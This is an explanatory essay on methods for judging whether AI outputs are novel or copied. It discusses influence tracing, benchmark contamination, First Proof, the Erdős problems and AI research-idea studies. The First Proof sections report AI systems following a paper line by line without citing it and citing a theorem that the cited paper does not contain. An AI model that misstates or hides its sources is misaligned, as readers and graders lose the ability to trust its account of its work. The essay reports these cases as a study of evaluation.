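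OLMoTrace searches for exact wording, so it misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

Influence tracing tries to get at causes. The influence of a document on an answer is the difference it made to the probability of that answer, and the exact way to measure it is to remove the document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model:

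influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x, θ) is the loss on document x. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and H is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around θ. Roughly, training on a document pushes the parameters in some direction, and the formula estimates how much a small push in that direction raises the probability of the answer.

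*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 easy mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points. For the factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million.

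For the mathematical questions, the models drew on documents that showed how to do that kind of problem, in formulas or in code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, whereas each factual question depended on its own set of documents. So the models had apparently learned a method rather than looking up answers. This is evidence that they do more than retrieve, but not evidence of much novelty, because the method was in the training data and only the numbers were new.

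The estimate relies on many approximations. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the corpus, and the calculation ignores some of the model's parameters and treats the fine-tuning stage very crudely. Ruis and colleagues did test the method on a small scale, by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But influence tracing requires the model's parameters and its training data, and outsiders have neither for the strongest models.

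### Contamination by paraphrase

Developers normally try to remove test questions from their training data, mostly by searching for long runs of identical words or characters, which misses paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. In one of its examples, a programming exercise asks for a function to flatten a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The test's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process. The training data had a function that did the same job by calling itself on each inner list, and the two programs share hardly any text.

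To find such pairs, they searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for the items closest in meaning to each test item. A language model then judged whether each close pair was a duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the filters together would have removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

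These are probably underestimates, because the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data and the judge missed some pairs that people had marked as duplicates. But the definition of a duplicate is broad, and includes training items that pose a more general problem or only supply the key insight. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so a large corpus would probably contain it, and a person who learned to program from a textbook would be "contaminated" in the same sense. The 100% figure partly reflects how elementary MBPP is. In CodeForces, too, the easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

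Plain copying also still happens. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the team publishes its data, so the mistake is no reason to think that Olmo is worse than models whose data are secret.

More surprisingly, training on near-copies of some test items can also raise a model's score on items that have no duplicate in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of the first half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the second half, although the model was not trained on rewrites of those problems. On a related set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%.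 They call this shallow generalization because the model improved on one benchmark but not at the wider skill.

The evidence for the "shallow" part is weaker than for the gain itself. A score of 28% on the detective puzzles is close to guessing, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. With MBPP, the training did carry over, raising accuracy on a related programming test from 55% to 67%. With ZebraLogic, rewritten puzzles barely helped and sometimes hurt.

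They also estimated the effect of duplicates at a realistic rate. From the MBPP search, they calculated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. When they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than uncontaminated versions on the unpracticed half. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated version got worse with further training. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment estimates how much contamination could raise scores on a test like MuSR rather than how much it has raised them.

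### Changing the rules of a familiar task

If the training data are secret, a researcher can change a familiar task so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. In base 10, 34 + 28 is 62. In base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, 34 + 28 is 63. A model that has learned how carrying works can do both sums, but one that has only memorized sums in base 10 will answer 62 to both.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered 11 tasks in this way. For example, they had models add in unusual bases, write programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but much worse than on the originals. Much of their skill therefore seemed tied to the usual version of each task.

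One objection is that the altered task may be harder for everyone. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, especially without pencil and paper, but we don't conclude that they are reciting when they add in base 10. As a precaution, Wu and colleagues asked the models simple questions to check that they had understood the new rule, which at least rules out the possibility that a model missed the change.

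A better control is to compare alterations that are equally hard but not equally common. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anybody uses 9 or 11, and the models generally did better in 8 and 16. Familiarity can explain this better than difficulty can, since carrying in base 8 is no simpler than in base 9.

Even so, success on an altered task proves little, because the altered version may also be in the training data. Textbooks explain arithmetic in any base, and the paper has been online since 2023. Its scores also come from models several generations old. A benchmark whose makers invent the rules from scratch gives better evidence of how current models cope with unfamiliar rules.

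### Later items, private items and what the developer knew

A simple way to get a test item that is not in the training data is to use one written after the developers stopped collecting data. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions two mathematics benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, that take their problems from recent arXiv papers for this reason. The method takes little work, but it has to be repeated for each new model, and it fails if the model can search the web. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that a result is new, because a theorem in last month's paper may be an old one that its author didn't know about, like the results in the withdrawn papers that Porto collected.

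Private test items avoid the date problem, but not the problem of shallow generalization. The second half of MuSR was effectively a private test, since the model had never practiced on those stories. The model's score on that half still rose by about 20 points after practice on the first half. A developer who knows what kind of question a test contains can produce thousands of similar ones without seeing the test.

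In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of general ability should present situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Otherwise the developer can solve the problem in advance, by writing a solution into the program or by choosing training data that amount to one. A chess program that follows its author's strategy may play games nobody has played before, but the author worked out how to play. On this view, a test item can be new to the model and still mostly measure how well the developer anticipated such items.

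Chollet designed the ARC benchmark on this principle. In its first version, the test taker sees a few examples of a colored grid before and after some transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, says people can solve all of the games.

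ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unpublished games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. At the lowest effort setting above none, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. These gaps suggest that many of the failures in the notes-only version came from lost memory rather than an inability to work out new rules.

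The number of actions is at least as informative as the score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its baseline. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that found solutions by trying everything would need far more actions than a person. In its notes, the model wrote the rules of each game in a compact algebra it made up as it played.

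This result is strong evidence that the model can learn rules it was not given, but it doesn't quite meet Chollet's requirement. The particular games were unpublished, but the format and some sample games are public, so a developer could have trained a model on many invented games of the same kind. A benchmark can probably meet the requirement fully only once, before anyone outside knows what it will look like. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

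### Problems that nobody has published

For a few months after mathematicians solve a problem, the only copy of the solution is often in their own files. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used such problems to test AI systems. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten questions that had come up in their own research, and anyone could try them on any AI system for a week before the answers came out.

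That first batch was an informal experiment. The organizers set no rules, did not grade the solutions and could not verify how much people had helped. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) says that AI systems solved most of the problems autonomously within the week. But OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that OpenAI staff chose the best of several attempts for some problems, and that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

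The second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter. Contributors supplied problems they had solved in at most eight pages, with nothing about the solution online. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except under an arrangement that stored no data. Each wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. The organizers then tried the candidate problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. None of the test models had solved any of the ten remaining problems.

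The organizers ran all four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a simple prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to propose, check and revise an argument. Thirty specialists graded the solutions, which were labeled with randomly assigned animal names to hide which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees, and it passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages and a penalty for wrong answers.

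| System | Solved in June (of 10) | Solved in October (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness, ETH Zurich and others) | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness) | 5 | not tested |
| Momus (harness, Princeton) | 1 | not tested |
| MerLean (harness) | not tested | 4 |
| Siege (harness, Anthropic) | not tested | 3 |
| Humanize (harness, open-weight model) | not tested | 0 |

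ProofCouncil might have scored seven in June if a technical fault had not left it without an answer to one problem. Siege submitted only five solutions in October.

In an often-cited finding from the June results, Abouzaid and colleagues say that the systems did better on problems close to published work. Their main example is Problem 2. Richard Schwartz, who wrote it, had recently proved that a Möbius band made of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the test, he replaced the paper with flat triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new version fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He also wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

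Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places, using the same terms and letter labels, and never cited it. Another cited two older papers on the subject but not his. The third cited him only as background to a different part of the argument. The referees said that a journal would probably have rejected the first solution outright for missing attribution, but a construction from six triangles in its second half surprised them.

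In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said she thought the three problems no system solved tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas their proofs needed. On Problem 4, where no system made substantial progress, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem practically the same as the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

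Still, this is an impression from ten problems, and nobody measured how far each one was from the literature. Two of the problems don't fit that impression very well. Problem 7 asked about a mathematical object that its contributors had just defined, and all four systems solved it, including the one that solved nothing else. The contributors had said in advance that the question was easy once someone understood the definition. In Problem 5, on equations with random noise, ProofCouncil's proof differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. It relied on a known lemma, but used it in a way the mathematicians had not.

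The October batch can't confirm the pattern, because each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, which leaves no unsolved group to compare. Attribution had improved but was still poor. First Proof (2026) reports that referees found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), both systems had web search on, as did MerLean, so they might have borrowed from related papers they found during the test as well as from their training data.

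If a problem is unpublished, a model can't have read the solution, but it may have read the method, and its citations are a poor guide to whether it has. In Problem 1, two systems used techniques close to those of the mathematician Turetsky without mentioning him. A referee couldn't be sure that they had drawn on his work but thought it reasonably likely, partly because the title of one of his papers shares keywords with the problem.

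Open problems, which nobody is known to have solved, can also be contaminated. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget remedy most of the faults of announced breakthroughs, such as silence about failed attempts, but not contamination. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, they treat contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the whole solution is already in the literature (people sometimes list a problem as open when an old paper has settled it). Toward the other extreme, the solution recombines known techniques in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it.

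### Retraining without the relevant data

None of these methods can show whether the model needed the text it had seen. Researchers can test this by removing material from the corpus, training a new model on the rest and seeing what it can still do. Influence tracing approximates this experiment.

Linguists have filtered training data to study grammar, which small models learn well enough to make the results interesting. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed every sentence that contained a particular construction, then tested whether the model could tell correct examples of it from incorrect ones. The models often could, so they must have learned it from indirect evidence in other sentences.

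*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) examines a construction so odd that it seems a learner would have to memorize it. In "a beautiful five days", "a" goes with the plural "five days", although it normally goes with a single thing. Misra and Mahowald trained models on about as much language as a child hears, once with sentences of this type and once without. Models that had never seen the construction still learned it better than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days".

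Misra and Mahowald then removed other material from the training data to find out how the models had learned the structure. The models seem to have learned it partly from phrases like "a few days", which also put "a" before a plural and are far more common. Without such phrases, the models did worse. For these models, then, "a beautiful five days" was a new structure, which they had put together from more ordinary ones. It is P-creative at best, since English speakers have long used it, but we know the models did not copy it, which we can't say of anything a commercial chatbot writes.

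The same experiment could, in principle, settle the case of the phone sonnet. If a model trained without the bicycle poem still wrote about a grieving lover, it hadn't needed that poem. But the corpus would contain hundreds of other mock love poems, and the researchers would have to decide which to remove. If they removed only close copies, the model could draw on the rest. If they removed all love poetry, the model might no longer be able to write a sonnet, and its failure wouldn't be evidence about the phone sonnet. The researchers would need a test for which poems count as the same, and the results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest how much a filter based on wording would leave in the corpus.

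The other limitation of retraining is cost. Misra and Mahowald could train many small models on 100 million words each, but repeating a leading company's training run to answer one question about one output would be far too expensive. Retraining can therefore show what language models can do without certain data, but not what a particular large model did.

### Models that stop at a fixed year

Researchers can train a model only on text written before a certain year. This excludes all later accounts of a discovery, including paraphrases and textbook accounts, so researchers don't have to decide which later documents resemble it. A few groups have built such models, one of which is talkie. If the dates are correct, anything such a model gets right about later science should be its own work.

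Barkeshli and colleagues list criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. In their view, a machine can make discoveries without going beyond human knowledge, as long as it goes beyond the knowledge it started with. Independent rediscovery is therefore a fair test of the ability to make discoveries, and has the advantage that we already know the right answer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test, which is to train a model on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Most of what the theory needed was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate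 on curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The missing parts were the idea of treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime and the equations that determine how much curvature there is.

General relativity makes predictions that graders could check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing close to the sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds. In 1915, with the full theory, he got 1.7. If a model derived the 1915 figure from sources that contained at most the 1911 one, it would be very hard to describe that as recombining phrases.

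Researchers would still need to check a positive result carefully for leaks. Digital libraries contain wrong dates, and a scan of a book from 1905 may include a preface from 1960. Developers may also introduce modern knowledge when they use a modern model to train the old one to hold a conversation. Researchers can look for such leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that can't answer questions about the First World War might still have been trained on a sentence about curved spacetime.

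The people who run the test could also give away the answer. If they ask the model whether gravity might be a kind of geometry, they have supplied the hardest step, much as the user supplied the phone for the sonnet. They can't avoid knowing the answer, so the test will never satisfy Chollet's requirement. The best they can do is set the prompts and grading rules before they start, and publish every attempt.

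A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers can now collect from the web, so a model trained only on the older text would probably be weaker in general. Very few physicists of the time would have passed the test either. Smaller discoveries from the years just after the cut-off might make a better first test. There are hundreds of them, so researchers could measure a success rate and see whether it falls as the discoveries get further from what was already in print.

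## New to the model and new to humanity

If a model trained only on text from before 1911 worked out general relativity, the theory would be new to the model but not to humanity, since physicists have taught it for a century. Boden drew this distinction for people long before large language models existed.

*Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. A P-creative idea (P for "psychological") must be surprising, valuable, and new to the person who comes up with it. An H-creative idea (H for "historical") must also be new to everybody else, so far as we know. Every H-creative idea is therefore P-creative, though most P-creative ideas have already occurred to someone else.

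Boden's example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden still regards the girl's remark as truly imaginative. However, if an adult had been talking around the topic with the girl, and had perhaps mentioned one or more of the key ideas, Boden says we might refuse to call her creative. A prompt can likewise supply a model with key ideas.

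Boden says that historians care about H-creativity (ideas new to humanity), while anyone who wants to know how a mind comes up with ideas should care about P-creativity (ideas new to that mind). People interested in language models differ in a similar way. A drug company needs molecules that are new to humanity. Someone who suspects that models only repeat what they have read is asking about novelty to the model. If a model trained only on text up to 1911 produced general relativity, that would be strong evidence against that suspicion, even though physicists already know the theory.

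Boden's definition is harder to apply to a model than to the girl, who has either read *Macbeth* or not. A model may have processed a passage once, among trillions of tokens, and kept nothing of it that anyone could recover. We could call an idea new to the model if the training data did not contain it, or we could instead call it new if the model could not have recalled it. The first definition is easier to test, and it is roughly what people mean when they ask whether a model has "seen" something. For a model that can search the web, we also have to count what it read while working.

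### Four combinations

Whether the model had seen an idea and whether people already knew it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | People already knew it | Nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had seen it | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes | An old published example that settles a question nobody had connected it with |
| The model had not seen it | "A beautiful five days", for the small models trained without that construction | A proof of an open problem, if there really is no earlier one |

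An idea can belong in the top right cell because a model may have read everything the idea follows from, even if nobody has had the idea and no document states it. In 1947 the mathematician Marshall Hall published an offhand example that disproves a conjecture Erdős made decades later, now number 707 in an online collection of Erdős's problems. The problem was still listed as open for years while the example was in print. People eventually noticed the connection without help from AI, but a model trained on Hall's paper could have identified it.

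In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold, to unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson was the first to propose fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial a few years later found some benefit. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge".

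A discovery like Swanson's connects facts that are already in the literature, but the connection itself is new, so the discovery was not "all in the training data." By Boden's standards the connection is H-creative and an example of the first of her three types of creativity, an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas. A model trained on much of the internet may have its greatest advantage over people in finding such connections, since no person can read both sets of papers in every field.

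### Ten "open" problems

The problems Paul Erdős posed over his long career include examples of all four combinations. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them and track which ones people have solved. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 41% of them solved.

In October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. The word "found" made the confusion easy because it can mean either coming up with a proof or looking one up. Weil deleted the post.

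An "open" label on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one, according to a description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5's ten answers were new only to Bloom and others who had not known of the papers. They were still useful, because a keyword search will miss an old solution that uses different terms from the problem or appears as a special case of a theorem about something else.

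### Seven hundred problems

Feng and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at Google DeepMind, then tried a much larger and more careful version of the exercise. In December 2025 they gave all 700 problems that Bloom's site still listed as open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own arguments in ordinary language, and after this check 212 answers remained as possibly correct. Human mathematicians then graded them. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark, often because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

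| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Sixty-three answers were technically correct, but most of these were worthless. Aletheia did not have the site's definitions, so it often took a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense that usually made the problem trivial. In other cases somebody had copied the problem wrongly or left out a condition. Problem 75 was misstated in Erdős's own paper. Aletheia found a nontrivial solution to the problem as printed, but outside experts told the team that he had meant to ask something else. Checking the proof by computer would not have revealed the misstatement.

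Feng and colleagues divided the 13 remaining answers into four categories. In the first version of the paper, the categories were:

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Found what seems to be the first correct answer to one of several questions | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Solved the problem, after which people located an earlier solution | 397, 659, 1089 |
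| Literature identification | Found that a published paper already had the solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

The first two categories contain the seemingly novel results, with five in the first version and four in the third. The team had at one stage counted nine, but ruled out some while checking the literature and others after showing the solutions to outside experts. Every correction was about whether the result was old or answered the intended question, not whether the mathematics was right. Feng and colleagues say this last check took longer than any other step, and describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

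The model produced an apparently new answer to fewer than 1% of the 700 problems. Feng and colleagues did not think any of the five results in their first version was enough for a research paper by itself, and they compare some to exercises for graduate students. The answer to problem 652 followed immediately from published theorems. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

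### Problems 1051 and 397

Problem 1051 is the best of the results. It concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow so fast that the number of digits roughly doubles, or more than doubles, from one term to the next. (The exact condition is that the lower limit of aₙ^(1/2ⁿ) is greater than 1.) Erdős asked whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

is always irrational for such a sequence, meaning that no fraction equals it. For one regular sequence this is easy to see. If aₙ = 2^(2ⁿ), the terms of the sequence are 4, 16, 256 and so on, and the sum is 1/2⁶ + 1/2¹² + 1/2²⁴ + …. Written in binary, it has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on, and zeros everywhere else. The gaps keep doubling, so the digits never settle into a repeating pattern, as they would for a fraction. The difficulty is to prove it for every sequence that grows this fast, however irregularly.

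Aletheia proved that the answer is yes. Its proof takes the classical approach of examining what is left of the sum after many terms and applying a criterion due to Kurt Mahler. Earlier work on closely related problems did not fully cover this one. Feng and colleagues say it is not obvious that any earlier human argument directly inspired the solution. They tentatively call it an early example of an AI system resolving a "slightly non-trivial" Erdős problem of mild wider interest. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini to generalize the solution, and that work became a research paper.

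The proof is probably this study's clearest example of something new to both the model and people. It used an old method to prove a new theorem, so how original it seems depends on whether we count the method or the theorem.

Problem 397 turned out quite differently. Let B(n) be the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, so that B(1) = 2, B(2) = 6, B(3) = 20 and B(4) = 70. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products from these numbers without using any of them twice. There are infinitely many. For every whole number a from 2 upward,

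B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1.

With a = 2, for example, c is 49, and the equation becomes 6 × 924 × B(49) = 20 × 70 × B(50). This is true because B(50) is 3.96 times B(49), and 6 × 924 is 3.96 times 20 × 70. Once someone has written down the formula, a good high school student can confirm it.

Aletheia answered the question with a simple counterexample. A combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later came up with the same one. People then noticed that problem 397 was a variant of a question used in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the result was not new to humanity. It may not have been new to either model, since solutions to olympiad questions circulate widely online and both systems may well have trained on a solution to this one.

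### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues filed problem 397 under independent rediscovery because they found no sign in the logs of Aletheia's reasoning that it had taken the answer directly from the earlier solution. They acknowledge that this is not enough. The logs cover only what the agent did while it worked, and the underlying model may have absorbed a solution during pretraining, either from the original source or from text based on it. The team calls this risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces, without credit, what it learned in training.

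People also copy earlier work without realizing it. In 1976 a US judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord". The judge could rule without knowing what had gone on in Harrison's head, because the two tunes were nearly identical and Harrison had certainly heard the first, which had been a hit. For a model, the equivalent evidence would be a close match and proof that the earlier work was in the training data. The Gemini study has some close matches, but it does not show what was in the training data.

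How much a match counts for by itself depends on how likely it would have been without copying. In terms of odds,

odds of copying after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if copied) ÷ (chance of a match if not copied)

A match with a short, natural proof is weak evidence of copying, because many solvers who had never seen the earlier proof would arrive at the same one. Suppose copying would always produce a match. If half of those solvers would produce one too, a match only doubles the odds of copying. If one in a thousand would, it multiplies the odds by a thousand. A match in arbitrary details, such as the letter labels that one system in First Proof shared with the paper it failed to cite, is therefore much stronger evidence.

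Most of the Erdős results were short and natural, which makes it hard to tell copying from rediscovery. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle reached the same counterexample as Aletheia, perhaps because it is an obvious one to try, or perhaps because all three drew on the same olympiad solution.

Nobody has found an earlier source for some of the AI solutions, but Feng and colleagues also think it highly plausible that people had already discovered all of these, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and had not thought them worth publishing. The earlier source found for Problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently did not realize that they had answered a question of Erdős's. Feng and colleagues say that results by people very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. Their explanation is that the AI solutions are so simple that they would have attracted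 no attention if a person had found them.

This suggests that the frequent redundancy comes mostly from the choice of problems. An easy problem can stay on a list of open problems for decades only if few people have tried it or nobody has noticed the answer. A system that can solve only the easy ones will therefore often rediscover forgotten answers, even if it never copies anything. Frequent redundancy is good evidence against large claims of H-creativity, but much weaker evidence that the models were reciting.

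By the time of the study, other groups had also announced results, and Terence Tao had started a public wiki to track them. Feng and colleagues counted eight Erdős problems that language models had fully solved on their own and three they had partly solved, including Aletheia's. One author, Kevin Barreto, helped produce four of the eight and says those proofs closely follow earlier human arguments. Three of the four seem to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Another of the eight, problem 281, is also on the paper's list of results that people announced as new and later found to be redundant.

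Such a count can also go down, and it soon became a poor guide to what models could do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946 about points a fixed distance apart, a result that obscurity can't explain. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the proof the first historically significant one from an AI model.

### Research ideas

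Outside mathematics, people usually judge whether an idea is new by asking experts. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran an experiment of this kind with more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, such as making models more factually accurate. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another language model then edited all the proposals into one style, so that reviewers could not easily tell from the writing which ones the AI had written.

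Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 for novelty and the AI proposals 5.64. When one of the experimenters picked the best AI proposals by hand, the average was 5.81. Both AI averages were higher than the human average by a statistically significant margin. The reviewers rated the AI proposals slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance.

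The reviewers compared each proposal with what they knew of the field, and no reviewer has read everything. Their scores therefore measure what Franceschelli and Musolesi call B-novelty, or novelty to the beholder. The human proposals may also have been weaker than the researchers' best work, because most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot for the study and may have kept their best ideas for their own papers.

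The model also seemed to have a limited stock of ideas. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others. A person who repeated ideas this often would not seem very inventive, but a reviewer who saw each idea only once would not know about the repetition.

In *All That Glitters is not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for the sources, rather than assume in good faith that the work was original. For 24% of the documents, the experts found an earlier work that the document either paraphrased, matching its method step by step, or borrowed from substantially. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the earlier works. They also found that automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this kind of borrowing.

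The results of both experiments can be correct. An expert who does not know the source may find a borrowed idea new, and may even prefer it because someone has already worked out the details. Some of the higher novelty ratings for AI proposals could therefore have come from old ideas that the raters did not recognize. Judging how bad the 24% figure is requires knowing how many human proposals would fail the same kind of search, since scientists often repeat earlier work without knowing it, and a determined reader can find a partial precedent for almost anything.

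Neither experiment tested whether the ideas worked. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing whether the ideas came from an AI or a human. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI ideas lost their earlier lead. Reviewers may have been rewarding the original proposals for sounding unusual, which is much easier than having an unusual idea that works when tested.

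All these results come from models that are about two years old, so they are much better evidence about how to test novelty than about what current models can do. Reviewers' first impressions, searches for sources and trials of the ideas led to three different conclusions about the same kind of output.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, a public dispute began over who had seen what first. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeats in the DNA of certain bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI had found a similar pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

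Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data. The agents collected over 200,000 examples of a type of enzyme called reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. From these they picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and they wrote reports on 20 of them. One system combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Anthropic named the system ART.

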